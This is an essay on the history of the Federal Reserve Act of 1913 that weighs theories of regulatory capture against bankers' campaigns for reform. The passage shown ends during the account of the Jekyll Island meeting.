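# Regulatory Capture and the Federal Reserve Act of 1913: Did the Banks Seek Their Own Regulator?

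## What was wrong with American banking before 1913?

The Federal Reserve System is the central bank of the United States. A central bank issues a country's currency and lends to other banks, especially in a crisis. When Congress created the Federal Reserve by passing the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913, the country had gone 77 years without a central bank and had lived through a series of banking panics.

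Prominent bankers, many of them from New York, had campaigned for a central bank for years, but many bankers attacked the bill to create one when it came before Congress in 1913. It became law anyway, and critics have since called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the new regulator served the banks at the public's expense. To judge these events, we need to know what problems the bankers were trying to fix, most of which went back to laws that Congress wrote during the Civil War.

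### Two kinds of bank and a rigid currency

American banks of the period held charters from either a state or the federal government. Before the Civil War, thousands of state banks printed their own notes, which lost value the farther they traveled from the issuing bank. The National Banking Acts of the 1860s created federally chartered national banks, whose notes were accepted at face value everywhere. A 10 percent tax then drove state bank notes out of use. State banks survived by taking deposits, and in 1906 there were 9,604 of them, compared with 6,053 national banks (Humpage 2023, *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*).

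The new currency was also meant to help pay for the war. The political scientist J. Lawrence Broz explains in *Origins of the Federal Reserve System* (1999) that national banks had to back their notes with government bonds, which created a market for the government's debt. Under the National Bank Act of 1864, a bank deposited bonds with the Treasury and received notes worth at most 90 percent of the bonds' value.

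The supply of notes therefore depended on the price and supply of bonds, regardless of how much cash the public needed. In the 1880s the government ran surpluses and paid down its debt. Bonds grew scarce and expensive, and banks withdrew their notes so that they could sell the bonds behind them at a profit. The economist George Selgin, in a policy analysis for the Cato Institute, reports that national bank notes fell from over $320 million in 1881 to just under $123 million in 1890, while business was generally growing. Congress eased the rule in 1900 by letting banks issue notes up to the full face value of their bonds, but notes still had to be backed by bonds.

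A bank that wanted extra notes for the autumn had to buy bonds to get them, and then had idle notes for the rest of the year. Other kinds of money could not meet the autumn demand. Congress had fixed the quantity of greenbacks, the government's own paper money, and the Treasury could issue gold certificates only against gold in its vaults. Reformers called such a currency "inelastic" and wanted an elastic one, whose quantity would rise and fall with the public's need for cash.

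### Banks without branches

National banks could not open branches, although the 1864 Act contained no explicit ban. The Act required a bank's organizers to name "the place" where it would do business, and the bank to operate from "an office or banking house" in that city. Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller of the Currency (the federal official who supervised national banks), read these phrases as a prohibition, as did his successors.

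The country had thousands of banks with a single office each. A bank in a farm town lent to farmers and to merchants who sold to farmers, so a bad crop hurt all its borrowers at once. Because it had no office elsewhere to collect checks or supply cash, it needed a correspondent, a larger bank in a city, where it kept deposits known as bankers' balances. City banks usually paid interest on these balances, while cash in the country bank's own vault earned nothing.

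### One dollar, three reserves

The law encouraged banks to deposit part of their reserves with other banks. A bank's reserve is the cash it must hold against what it owes its customers. The *National Bank Act* set the reserve at 25 percent of notes and deposits for national banks in certain named cities, and at 15 percent for country banks. But a country bank could keep three fifths of its reserve as a balance with a bank in one of those cities, so it had to hold only 6 percent in its own vault. A bank in a named city could keep half of its reserve in New York.

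Suppose a farmer in Ohio deposits a one-dollar gold coin in a country bank that already has enough cash in its vault. The bank sends the coin to its correspondent bank in Cincinnati and counts its balance there as a dollar of reserves. The Cincinnati bank sends the coin on to New York and counts its balance there the same way. The New York bank puts the coin in its vault and counts it too, so the three banks together report three dollars of reserves from one coin.

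The New York bank had to hold only 25 cents in cash against the dollar it owed the Cincinnati bank, so it could lend out the other 75 cents. It usually lent to stockbrokers through call loans, which were secured by stocks and bonds and which the bank could demand back at any time. If the 75 cents left the bank as cash, the Ohio and Cincinnati banks still each counted a full dollar in reserves, with only 25 cents in cash behind both.

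At harvest, the farmer has to pay hired hands in cash and asks for the dollar back. The Ohio bank draws on Cincinnati, Cincinnati draws on New York, and the New York bank calls in its loan to the broker, who borrows from somebody else or sells stock. This works for one dollar, but from August to November country banks all over the West and South drew on New York at the same time, and the New York banks called in loans together. Interest rates rose, and in a bad year brokers could find neither new lenders nor buyers for their stock.

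The reserve rules made matters worse. A bank that paid out cash soon fell below its required reserve ratio, and the law then barred it from making new loans until it had restored the reserve. If it failed to do so within thirty days of a warning, the Comptroller could appoint a receiver to wind it up. Regulators were lenient in a general panic, as Humpage notes, but a cautious banker could not count on that.

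Over time, banks held less cash relative to their deposits. Humpage puts the ratio of bank deposits to vault cash at a little over four to one in 1879 and nearly nine to one in 1907. Deposits that banks kept with other banks were also concentrated in a few institutions. According to Selgin's Cato Institute paper, New York banks held about $500 million of other banks' money around the time of the 1907 panic, roughly 35 percent of all such balances, and six national banks held four fifths of that $500 million.

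### The panics and what they cost

In most years the autumn squeeze only made credit more expensive. But five times between the Civil War and 1913, the squeeze or some other shock led to a major panic. In a panic, unlike a run on one bank, depositors take their money out of the banks altogether instead of moving it to a safer one. In the worst panics, even sound banks "suspended payments", meaning they stopped turning deposits into cash. Suspensions lasted one to three months. Employers could not get cash for wages, and people who needed currency bought it from brokers at a premium.

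The table uses Broz's figures for suspensions, output and business failures. The triggers listed for the first four panics follow Richardson and Sablik's *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*.

| Panic | Trigger | Payments suspended? | Fall in industrial production | Rise in debts of failed businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Failure of Jay Cooke and Co., a merchant bank with large railroad investments | Yes | 6.9% | No figure |
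| 1884 | Failure of a New York bank and a related brokerage | No | 4.0% | 80.7% |
| 1890 | Failure of a New York brokerage | No | 2.9% | 62.9% |
| 1893 | Runs on banks in the interior | Yes | 26.6% | 389.2% |
| 1907 | Runs on New York trust companies | Yes | 28.5% | 130.4% |

Broz compares the months of each panic with the same months a year earlier, so his figures measure the economy near its low point and include any recession already under way. Yearly figures show smaller declines. Tallman (2012), in *The Panic of 1907*, reports that industrial production fell 9 percent in 1893, 7.5 percent in 1894, and nearly 17 percent from 1907 to 1908. By either measure, 1893 and 1907 were far worse than 1884 and 1890, which the economic historian Elmus Wicker classes as only "incipient" panics.

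O. M. W. Sprague, the Harvard economist who wrote the standard history of these crises in 1910, blamed suspension for the deeper slumps. Rockoff (2013) points out in *O.M.W. Sprague (the Man who “Wrote the Book” on Financial Crises)* that Sprague never tested whether deeper slumps had instead caused suspension. Sprague relied on timing, since the contraction deepened after banks had suspended, and on the fact that firms without cash cannot pay workers. Rockoff cites later statistical work by James and Weiman that supports Sprague's view.

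The harvest explains much of the timing of panics, but not all of it. The 1884 panic began in May, and the runs of 1893 were worst in July and August. Fear that the Treasury would run out of gold contributed to the 1893 panic.

### The panic of 1907

By 1907 New York had a new kind of institution, the trust company, which held a state charter, took deposits much as banks did, and could make investments that the law denied to national banks. According to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*, trust companies held cash worth about 5 percent of their deposits, compared with 25 percent for the city's national banks. Most of them also did not belong to the New York Clearing House, the association through which the city's banks settled checks daily. The Clearing House was the nearest thing the country had to a central bank. In a crisis it issued loan certificates, which members accepted from each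 other in place of cash so they could save their cash for depositors.

Money was already tight in 1907. The Bank of England had acted to stop gold from flowing to America, and by May business activity was shrinking. On October 16 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles W. Morse, tried and failed to corner the stock of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks linked to the two men. The Clearing House examined those that were its members, declared them solvent, lent them money and forced Heinze and Morse out, which calmed the depositors.

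The runs then moved to the trust companies. The president of the Knickerbocker Trust was an associate of Morse, and on October 21 the bank that cleared Knickerbocker's checks asked the Clearing House to lend to Knickerbocker. The Clearing House refused because Knickerbocker was not a member. The request went next to J. P. Morgan, the country's leading investment banker. Morgan sent Benjamin Strong, later the first head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to examine the books, but Strong could not establish in time whether the company was solvent, and Morgan declined too. The next day, Knickerbocker paid out nearly $8 million and then closed. It reopened five months later with new capital.

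The interest rate on call loans went from 9.5 to 70 percent on the day Knickerbocker closed and to 100 percent two days later. Morgan changed course and began raising money from other bankers. He and his partners in the effort raised $25 million for the trust companies, $10 million for savings banks and $25 million for the stock exchange. When a large brokerage was about to fail, Morgan arranged for the U.S. Steel Corporation to buy the coal and iron company whose shares the brokerage had pledged for its loans. President Theodore Roosevelt had first given assurances that the purchase would bring no antitrust case. In all, Humpage reports, Morgan raised about $100 million. The Treasury placed another $38 million in national banks.

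This was not enough to keep country banks from pulling their balances out of New York. On October 26 the Clearing House finally issued loan certificates, and its members restricted cash withdrawals. Banks in the interior did the same. Currency sold at a premium that reached 4 percent on a few days, which helped draw gold from abroad, and by the end of February 1908 the panic was over. Real national output fell by about 12 percent in the slump. New York's trust companies lost over 36 percent of their deposits between August and December, while deposits at the city's national banks rose by about 6 percent.

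The rescue had depended on one man, Pierpont Morgan, who was 70. Senator Nelson Aldrich, the Republican who would lead the next attempt at reform, warned that the country "may not always have Pierpont Morgan" (Financial History, 2023).

Scholars disagree about whether the panic showed that the country needed a central bank. Broz attributes the rigid currency to the lack of one, since no institution could lend newly issued cash when everyone wanted it at once. Tallman finds no compelling evidence for a central bank in the events of 1907. Sprague thought the six largest New York banks could have prevented the suspension by pooling their reserves. Chicago's trust companies, which belonged to the clearing house, came through the panic fairly steadily.

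Selgin makes a more basic objection, blaming the bond rule and the lack of branches. Canada also had a gold standard and an autumn harvest, and it had no central bank, yet it escaped panics. Its few dozen banks issued notes freely and had over a thousand branches among them. This is strong evidence that the American rules did much of the damage, but weaker evidence about what Congress could have done in 1908, when small American banks had the political strength to block nationwide branching. Sprague saw merits in branches but did not list preventing panics among them.

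### Who wanted what

Panics were a danger to the largest New York banks, but these banks also had the most to lose from any reform that reduced the flow of reserves into the city, which was a large part of their business. By October 1913 the eight largest managed $462.2 million of other banks' money, against $361 million for individual depositors, according to Selgin's Cato Institute analysis. Bankers in Chicago and other big Midwestern cities wanted to take some of that business from the East and to expand at the expense of small rural banks. They led the early push for looser rules on notes, often combined with proposals for branch banking.

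Country bankers feared branch banking. In 1903 a meeting of bankers from Kansas and Nebraska condemned it as "unpatriotic, un-American, unbusinesslike." Country bankers also distrusted New York, with some reason, because in 1893 the New York banks had held back currency that country banks needed. State banks and trust companies profited from lighter regulation. When the Clearing House asked trust companies in 1903 to hold a 10 percent cash reserve, less than half of what national banks held, most preferred to stay out of the Clearing House.

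Farmers paid more for credit in the months when they had to borrow, and the Populists, the farmers' movement of the 1890s, blamed a conspiracy of eastern bankers. Sprague thought this yearly rise in rates reminded banks to keep their affairs in order. Merchants and manufacturers relied on short-term loans, and a suspension could leave a sound firm unable to meet its payroll. They had less reason than the bankers to care which banks held the reserves, as long as they could get credit and cash when they needed them.

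The Act that emerged from these quarrels set up regional Reserve Banks, twelve in the end, which could issue currency and lend to member banks against short-term business loans. The member banks owned the Reserve Banks, but Congress placed over them a Federal Reserve Board in Washington, with two government officials and five members appointed by the president, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Jekyll Island and the Creation of the Federal Reserve* (2010). Membership was mandatory for national banks and optional for state banks and trust companies.

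## What does capture theory claim?

Bankers campaigned for a central bank, and banks ended up owning the Reserve Banks, so critics understandably speak of capture. The word has no settled meaning. Some writers use it when an industry obtains a law for its own benefit, and others when an industry gradually wins over an agency that Congress created to restrain it. Both ideas arose in opposition to an older and more trusting view of regulation.

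### Regulation in the public interest

Public interest theory holds that regulation arises to correct market failures for the public's benefit. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) traced the theory to two assumptions common from the 1880s to the 1950s: that markets work badly when left alone, and that regulation costs almost nothing. Anyone who accepts both can explain a regulation simply by pointing to a market failure.

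The theory fits 1913 easily. A bank that keeps little cash in its vault earns more but makes a suspension more likely, and employers and workers who had no say in the decision bear part of the loss. A central bank that can lend newly issued cash in the autumn is a plausible remedy. But if Selgin is right about the bond rule and the lack of branches, Congress was correcting its own mistakes as well as a market failure.

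Posner reasoned that if the public interest theory of regulation were true, governments would mostly regulate monopolies and industries that impose large costs on outsiders. Economists had found no such pattern in some fifteen years of research. Governments closely regulated airlines, trucking, taxis and stockbroking, where it was hard to find a market failure that justified regulation. Defenders of the theory replied that agencies start with honest purposes and then suffer from bad management. But in many cases the industry had wanted the bad result. American Telephone and Telegraph, for example, pressed for state regulation because it wanted to end competition among telephone companies. Posner did not think such cases were decisive, because other groups had supported the same laws.

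He saw a more basic gap in the theory, which does not explain how a belief about the public good becomes a statute. A policy may help 51 percent of voters and harm the other 49 percent far more, and the majority is unlikely to vote against it.

### Agencies that grow old

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of independent regulatory commissions, which are boards of several members outside the ordinary government departments. The oldest federal example was the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads.

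The cycle begins when years of public anger at an industry produce a statute. The young commission pursues the industry energetically, although the industry's lawyers know the business better than the commissioners do. Then the public loses interest and Congress stops watching. The commissioners now deal mainly with the industry, and they come to value calm relations and see problems as the industry does. In its old age the commission mostly protects existing firms and arrangements.

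Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, expected something like this as early as 1892, when he advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the Interstate Commerce Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal, so the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome and is not evidence of what the commissioners later did. The same caution applies to whatever bankers wrote before 1913 about a future central bank.

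Posner found the life-cycle theory unsatisfactory. Customers also have a stake in what an agency does, and he saw nothing in the theory to explain why only the regulated firms should win it over. It was also unclear why an industry strong enough to control an agency could not have stopped Congress from creating it. Nor does the theory explain whose interests will prevail when one agency regulates competitors. The ICC came to regulate railroads, truckers and barge lines, much as the Federal Reserve would deal with both New York banks and country banks.

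In Posner's account, the ICC's history was also the reverse of what capture theory predicts. Railroads supported the 1887 Act because it helped them maintain their price agreements. Later laws, such as the Hepburn Act, which let the ICC set maximum rates, were less favorable to them.

Barry Weingast's doctoral thesis (1978) offered a mechanism that the life cycle lacked. In his model, an agency serves a mass group such as consumers for as long as the issue affects how they vote. When it no longer does, producers dominate the agency's policy. A captured agency can revive when voters start to care again. If the model applies to the Federal Reserve, it matters how long ordinary voters went on caring about panics after 1907.

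### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He did not assume that agencies start out free of industry influence. He and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. In the 1971 paper, he tried to explain why regulation exists and persists if it fails at its stated purpose.

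Scholars now rarely discuss regulatory capture without citing Stigler's article, though he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also wasn't the first to argue that industries manipulate their regulators. Carrigan and Coglianese list several forerunners, among them Bernstein and the historian Gabriel Kolko, whose 1963 book covers the years of the Federal Reserve Act. Stigler's contribution was to treat regulation as a product, with a demand and a supply.

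Industries demand regulation because only government can compel people. An industry can profit from that power in four ways, and the most obvious is a subsidy. But firms often prefer something else, because they usually have to share a subsidy with the whole industry, including newcomers. For example, when leading universities lobby successfully for more research money, other universities compete for it.

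Control of entry is worth more. If a trucking company needs a regulator's permission to serve a route, the companies already on that route can keep their customers. A new rule that exempts existing firms has a similar effect, since only newcomers bear its cost. An industry may also want the government to hold back substitutes for its product, or to promote goods used with it. It may also want the government to fix prices above the competitive level, which firms find hard to do by themselves because each gains by undercutting the others.

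Some rules already limited competition among American banks before 1913. The 10 percent tax on state bank notes removed a substitute for national bank notes, and the bar on branches protected country banks from large city competitors. This doesn't prove that banks obtained either rule, since the tax served Civil War finance and the bar on branches began with a Comptroller of the Currency. But country bankers later defended the bar, as Stigler's theory predicts.

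Politicians supply regulation and need votes and money in return. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million depositors one dollar a year and passes the $10 million to ten banks. No depositor will spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar, and one who did would have trouble punishing a senator for a single vote among hundreds. Each bank, however, gains a million dollars a year, which gives it good reason to hire lawyers, contribute to campaigns, find jobs for party members and send work to politicians' law firms. Ten banks can also agree on a request, and notice if one is not paying its share, far more easily than ten million depositors can.

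Large groups can also win favorable regulation. Posner noted that farmers, pharmacists, barbers and truckers, who are all numerous, had obtained a great deal of it, while highly concentrated industries seemed to obtain less. Ten thousand firms that give one dollar each raise as much as ten firms that give $1,000 each, and they have more votes. Stigler himself called the channels of politics "gross or filtered or noisy" and accepted that smaller firms could sometimes do better in politics than in the market.

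The economist Sam Peltzman, later a colleague of Stigler's, saw this firsthand. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that was considering more competition for railroads and truckers. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays introduced by Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales, he recalls a lecture from Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House. Ford told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, so the plan had to die, and it did. In 1913, country banks were spread across the nation in much the same way, unlike the large New York banks.

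Stigler's evidence supported much less than he claimed. He used oil import quotas as an illustration and ran statistical tests on two kinds of state regulation, truck limits and occupational licensing. In the 1930s, states where trucks mattered more to farmers set looser limits on truck size and weight. States with short railroad hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set stricter ones. Larger occupations tended to obtain licensing laws earlier, though he described those results as "not robust."

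Carrigan and Coglianese report that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed explanations for both findings that don't involve capture. States with long railroad hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, which made heavy trucks more useful and less dangerous. States may have licensed large occupations first because those occupations had more customers to protect. Neither test concerned banks, so applying the theory to the Federal Reserve Act requires separate evidence.

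Peltzman studied the licensing of new banks in *Entry in commercial banking* (1965). In *Federal Deposit Insurance*, Economides and Hubbard argue that the federal guarantee of bank deposits, which Congress created in 1933, helped small banks, mostly in states that banned branches, at the expense of large banks with offices in many places. If so, one part of the industry used the government against another, and it would be meaningless to say that "the banks got what they wanted."

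### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model. A regulator sets the price *p* that an industry may charge, and wants as much political support as possible. Support, *M*, depends on the price and on the industry's profit, π:

*M* = *M*(*p*, π)

Support falls as the price rises, because customers object, and it rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit is zero when the price just covers cost, climbs until the price reaches the monopoly level, and then falls because too many customers stop buying.

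Now let the regulator raise the price by a small amount. Call the support lost for each extra dollar on the price *a*, and the support gained for each extra dollar of profit *b*. Both are positive numbers. Write π′(*p*) for the extra profit that each extra dollar on the price brings in. The regulator should keep raising the price as long as the gain, *b* × π′(*p*), is larger than the loss, *a*. At the best price the two are equal, which gives:

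π′(*p*) = *a* / *b*

Since *a* and *b* are both positive, π′(*p*) must be positive too, which means profit is still rising at the price the regulator picks. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the regulator's price must be below it.

If a product costs $20 per unit to make and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, profit is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*), which peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. If the regulator loses as much support from each $1 increase in price as it gains from each $40 of industry profit, it maximizes (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) − 40*p*. It therefore sets a price of $40, which gives the industry a profit of $1,200, three quarters of the monopoly profit.

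The regulator stops short of $60 because going from $59 to $60 would raise profit by only one dollar, from $1,599 to $1,600, while customers would pay a dollar more on each of the 40 units they still buy. If angering customers lost the regulator no support, it would raise the price to $60. If each dollar added to the price lost it as much support as $80 of profit wins, it would keep the price at $20 and the industry would gain nothing.

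The model implies that bankers' complaints about a bill do not show that they lost, because an industry that gets three quarters of what it could have will still complain about the missing quarter. But the model simplifies regulation to one price and one industry with one profit, which suits railroads or electricity better than central banking. The framers of the 1913 Act had to decide who would issue currency, where banks would keep their reserves and who would sit on the Board, and bankers disagreed with one another about most of these questions.

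### Tests for capture

The economic theory is hard to refute because it allows for so many outcomes. Posner complained in 1974 that almost any observation could be reconciled with it. For example, the car industry had few firms and many employees, which should have given it both organization and votes, yet it got safety and emission rules it did not want. A defender of the theory could reply that so few firms can restrain competition privately and have little need of the government's help.

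Stigler proposed in 1975 that scholars should deduce the "truly intended effects" of a policy from its actual effects. This makes capture easier to claim, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer. Under this rule, if the New York banks grew richer after 1914, the Act was meant to enrich them, even if the money came from lending to Europe during the First World War.

Carpenter and David Moss, a historian at Harvard Business School, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself." To show that it has happened, a scholar has to do three things:

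1. Say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry.
3. Show that the industry sought this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few cases meet this standard. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it, the closest American example, but they have doubts even about that one. They accept that requiring proof of intent may cause scholars to miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are currently more common.

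The first test is the hardest to apply to 1913. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using the statute as the measure of the public interest, so that capture means a departure from what Congress intended. That works for an agency whose founding law is not in dispute, but it cannot settle whether the Federal Reserve Act was itself captured, because the statute would be judged by its own standard. The test needs an outside measure, such as whether the Act offered the public fewer suspensions and cheaper autumn credit without unacceptable drawbacks. The second test then requires a comparison with the law that Congress would have passed without pressure from bankers. Proof that bankers met, wrote a plan and lobbied for it is relevant only to the third test.

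Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no such regulation. The alternative to the Federal Reserve Act was the system that had failed in 1907, so Congress could have tilted the law toward the banks and still left the public better off. Selgin would instead compare the Act with a country that had freed its banks to issue notes and open branches, and the Act looks much worse by that comparison.

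### Seeking a regulator and capturing one

Looking back on Stigler's theory after fifty years, Peltzman thought it explained what happens once a regulator exists much better than why regulators are created. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist a new regulator. They fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era (the reform period in which Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act), the labor laws of the 1930s, and the social regulation of the 1970s. After losing, they usually gained a prominent role in the new agencies' work.

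Peltzman argues that firms spend years learning to deal with the institutions they have, and that a new regulator makes that knowledge worthless. The existing system therefore survives until keeping it becomes too politically damaging. In his example, trucking, Ford killed reform in 1971 but made it a priority as president in 1975, when inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the government was paying for bankrupt railroads. Within about five years, everything on the old committee's agenda was law. The panic of 1907 may have discredited the National Banking system in a similar way.

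Whether an industry sought regulation and whether it later captured the regulator therefore need separate evidence. The commissions Bernstein described were captured although the industry had not asked for them. An industry can also ask for a regulator that goes on to serve the public well. Bernstein remarked in the 1961 article *The Regulatory Process* that no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so firms and safety regulators may want much the same thing. Similarly, no sound banker wanted a panic, but a New York banker could want panics prevented in a way that kept the country's reserves in New York.

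The table lists what we would expect to find behind a law like the Federal Reserve Act if each theory were true. None of these authors made such a list for the Federal Reserve, so the entries apply their general arguments to banking.

| Theory | Who lobbies for the law | Who opposes it | What the text grants | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest theory | People whom panics hurt, including merchants, depositors and some bankers | Those who gain from the existing flaws | Powers that deal with the causes of panics | The public, and banks through greater stability |
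| Bernstein's life cycle | An angry public and its representatives | The banks | Real restraints on banks | The public at first, and the banks years later |
| Stigler's theory | The banks with the most to gain | Rival banks, and hardly any customers | Subsidies, barriers to entry, limits on substitutes or fixed prices | The banks that lobbied |
| Peltzman's model | Several organized groups, including banks | The same groups, each objecting to the others' gains | A compromise that gives the banks less than they asked for | The banks in part, and other groups with votes |

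Lobbying by bankers is weak evidence because it is compatible with every theory here except Bernstein's. Bankers' opposition in 1913 counts against Stigler's theory if it came from the same banks that had campaigned for reform, but much less so if it came from their rivals. Peltzman's model allows for either. To tell the theories apart, we have to know which bankers asked for which provisions, and which of those provisions Congress kept.

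## How did bankers campaign for reform before 1913?

The bankers who campaigned for reform in the 1890s wanted fewer rules and had little interest in a central bank. They asked Congress to drop the bond rule and let national banks issue asset currency, notes backed by a bank's general assets, mostly loans. A country bank that ran short of cash in September could then print its own notes, pay them out to farmers, and redeem them when they came back after the harvest.

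### Asset currency and its enemies

Baltimore's bankers drew up the model for these proposals in 1894. Most versions included a guarantee fund equal to 5 percent of the notes, to repay people holding a failed bank's notes. The movement then stalled while its supporters fought "free silver", a demand for unlimited silver coinage that threatened the gold standard. William McKinley's election as president in 1896 revived the movement.

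In 1897 some 300 businessmen from more than 100 cities met in Indianapolis and asked Congress to appoint a commission on the currency. The House agreed, but the Senate, led by Aldrich, refused. The convention then appointed its own commission, and J. Laurence Laughlin, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote its 600-page report. According to Selgin's Cato Institute paper, the report mentioned a central bank once, in passing. Congress rejected the report's asset currency plan but used other parts in the Gold Standard Act of 1900, which relaxed the bond rule slightly.

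Many of the plans also called for branch banking. Laughlin had criticized the Baltimore plan because it gave banks no good way to collect one another's notes, so extra notes issued in the autumn might still be circulating in the spring. Canadian banks collected notes through their branches, and American reformers wanted to copy this system.

This turned the country banks, which already feared branch banking, against asset currency. One country banker predicted in 1902 that the big-city banks would open branches wherever they pleased and "would soon drive the local institutions out of business." Country bankers resisted even bills that left branches out, because they assumed branches would come next.

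Charles Fowler, a New Jersey Republican who chaired the House banking committee, introduced several asset currency bills between 1902 and 1907. The American Bankers Association endorsed them, but the largest New York banks, which had a correspondent business to protect, did not. They called Fowler's notes "second-class currency" and arranged for Aldrich to introduce a rival bill in 1903 that would have let banks issue notes against state, city and railroad bonds. Democrats stopped that bill with a filibuster. Aldrich, who told one reformer that the currency was "as good as gold," saw no need for larger changes.

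William Jennings Bryan, who led the populist wing of the Democratic Party, opposed asset currency because he thought only the government should issue paper money. He was Wall Street's best-known critic, but he worked against the same bills as small country banks and the biggest New York banks.

### Warburg's case for a central bank

By 1907 some supporters of asset currency had given up on it. Frank Vanderlip favored deregulation while he worked in McKinley's Treasury. He then joined National City Bank, which became the largest holder of country banks' balances. In 1906 he wrote a report for the New York Chamber of Commerce that proposed a central bank. The timing suggests that his new employer's interests influenced him. But Laughlin, a professor with no bank's interests to protect, also gave up on letting every bank issue its own notes.

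Paul Warburg was the most persistent advocate of a central bank. He came from a German banking family and became a partner in the New York investment bank Kuhn, Loeb and Co. in 1902. In *Principles That Must Underlie Monetary Reform in the United States* (1910), he described panics as infections of the economy "by the germ distrust." There was never enough gold to pay everyone at once, so the system depended on people's willingness to accept bank credit in place of cash. Warburg wanted to pool banks' reserves in one institution that would always turn a bank's sound short-term loans into cash, so that no bank had a reason to hoard it.

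He turned this into a plan for a "United Reserve Bank" in a speech of March 1910, and the Merchants' Association of New York distributed thousands of copies. The country's banks would own the new bank, with dividends limited to about 4 percent and any further profit going to the government. It would have a head office in Washington and about twenty branches. It would buy business loans with up to 28 days left to run directly from its members, and loans of up to 90 days if an association of local banks guaranteed them. Gold would cover at least a third of the notes it issued. Bankers' associations would choose three fifths of the board, and the shareholders would choose another fifth, preferably merchants and manufacturers. The rest would be government officials and people they nominated.

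Selgin objects that Warburg assumed the German system was ideal and never asked what caused American panics. He contrasts Warburg with Walter Bagehot, the English writer whose *Lombard Street* is the classic work on central banking. Bagehot thought it dangerous for a whole country to depend on one reserve at the Bank of England, and he accepted the arrangement only because nobody could persuade the English to abolish it. This is a good objection to Warburg's diagnosis. But America's reserves were already concentrated in a few New York banks, which had no duty to lend them in a panic, and Bagehot advised that whoever holds the reserve should lend it freely.

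Many bankers outside New York would accept a central bank only if Wall Street did not control it. Warburg (1930) reports in *The Federal Reserve System* that in 1909 the *Banking Law Journal* asked banks around the country whether they favored a central bank "if not controlled by Wall Street or any monopolistic interest." Of the 5,613 that replied, about 60 percent said yes and 33 percent said no. Most of those that said no doubted that anyone could keep Wall Street out.

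### Aldrich changes his mind

The panic of 1907 forced Congress to act, but its members could not agree on a permanent reform. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 1908 let groups of national banks issue emergency notes against bonds or business loans, with the Treasury's approval and subject to a heavy tax. Few bankers liked the act. Banks used the notes in only one crisis, at the outbreak of war in 1914, and the notes worked well.

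The Act also created the National Monetary Commission, a group of 18 members of Congress, to study the banking system and recommend changes. Aldrich chaired it and ran it almost alone. A. Piatt Andrew, the Harvard economist who wrote its report, later called it "a one-man show." In the summer of 1908 Aldrich took members of the Commission to England, France and Germany, all of which had central banks. According to Romero's *Jekyll Island* (2015), Aldrich defended bond-backed notes before the trip and returned convinced that the European system was worth copying.

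Back in New York, Aldrich told Warburg that the only fault in his ideas was that they were too timid. Warburg thought Americans would never accept a full central bank, but Aldrich disagreed.

Selgin argues that the National Monetary Commission was biased toward central banks from the start. It published nine volumes on German banking, five on French banking and three on English banking, but only two on Canada's. He is wrong, though, to complain that it hardly mentioned the bond rule. The Commission's report (1912) lists 17 defects of American banking, and the fourth is that the supply of banknotes depended on the amount and price of government bonds. But the list omits the lack of domestic branches. Aldrich defended the omission by saying that people preferred to deal with local bankers they knew. Selgin replies that, if so, country banks did not need a law to keep competitors out. Aldrich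 could have made a stronger argument by pointing to the country bankers' votes, which had helped to defeat Fowler's bills.

### Jekyll Island

By the fall of 1910 Aldrich had a mass of research and no bill. He arranged a private meeting at the Jekyll Island Club, a resort for millionaires off the coast of Georgia, where six men worked for more than a week in late November. Richardson and Romero, in *The Meeting at Jekyll Island*, list them:

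- Nelson Aldrich
- Arthur Shelton, his private secretary, who was also secretary of the Commission
- A. Piatt Andrew, by then assistant secretary of the Treasury
- Henry Davison, a partner at J. P. Morgan and Co.
- Frank Vanderlip, by then president of National City Bank
- Paul Warburg

Vanderlip later remembered that Benjamin Strong was there too, but no other account places him on the island. Strong helped revise the plan afterwards.

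Aldrich told the men to come one at a time to a railroad terminal in New Jersey and board his private car. They pretended to be going duck hunting, and Warburg brought a hunter's outfit although he had never shot a duck. They used only first names in front of the staff. Andrew did not tell his boss, the Treasury secretary, where he was going.

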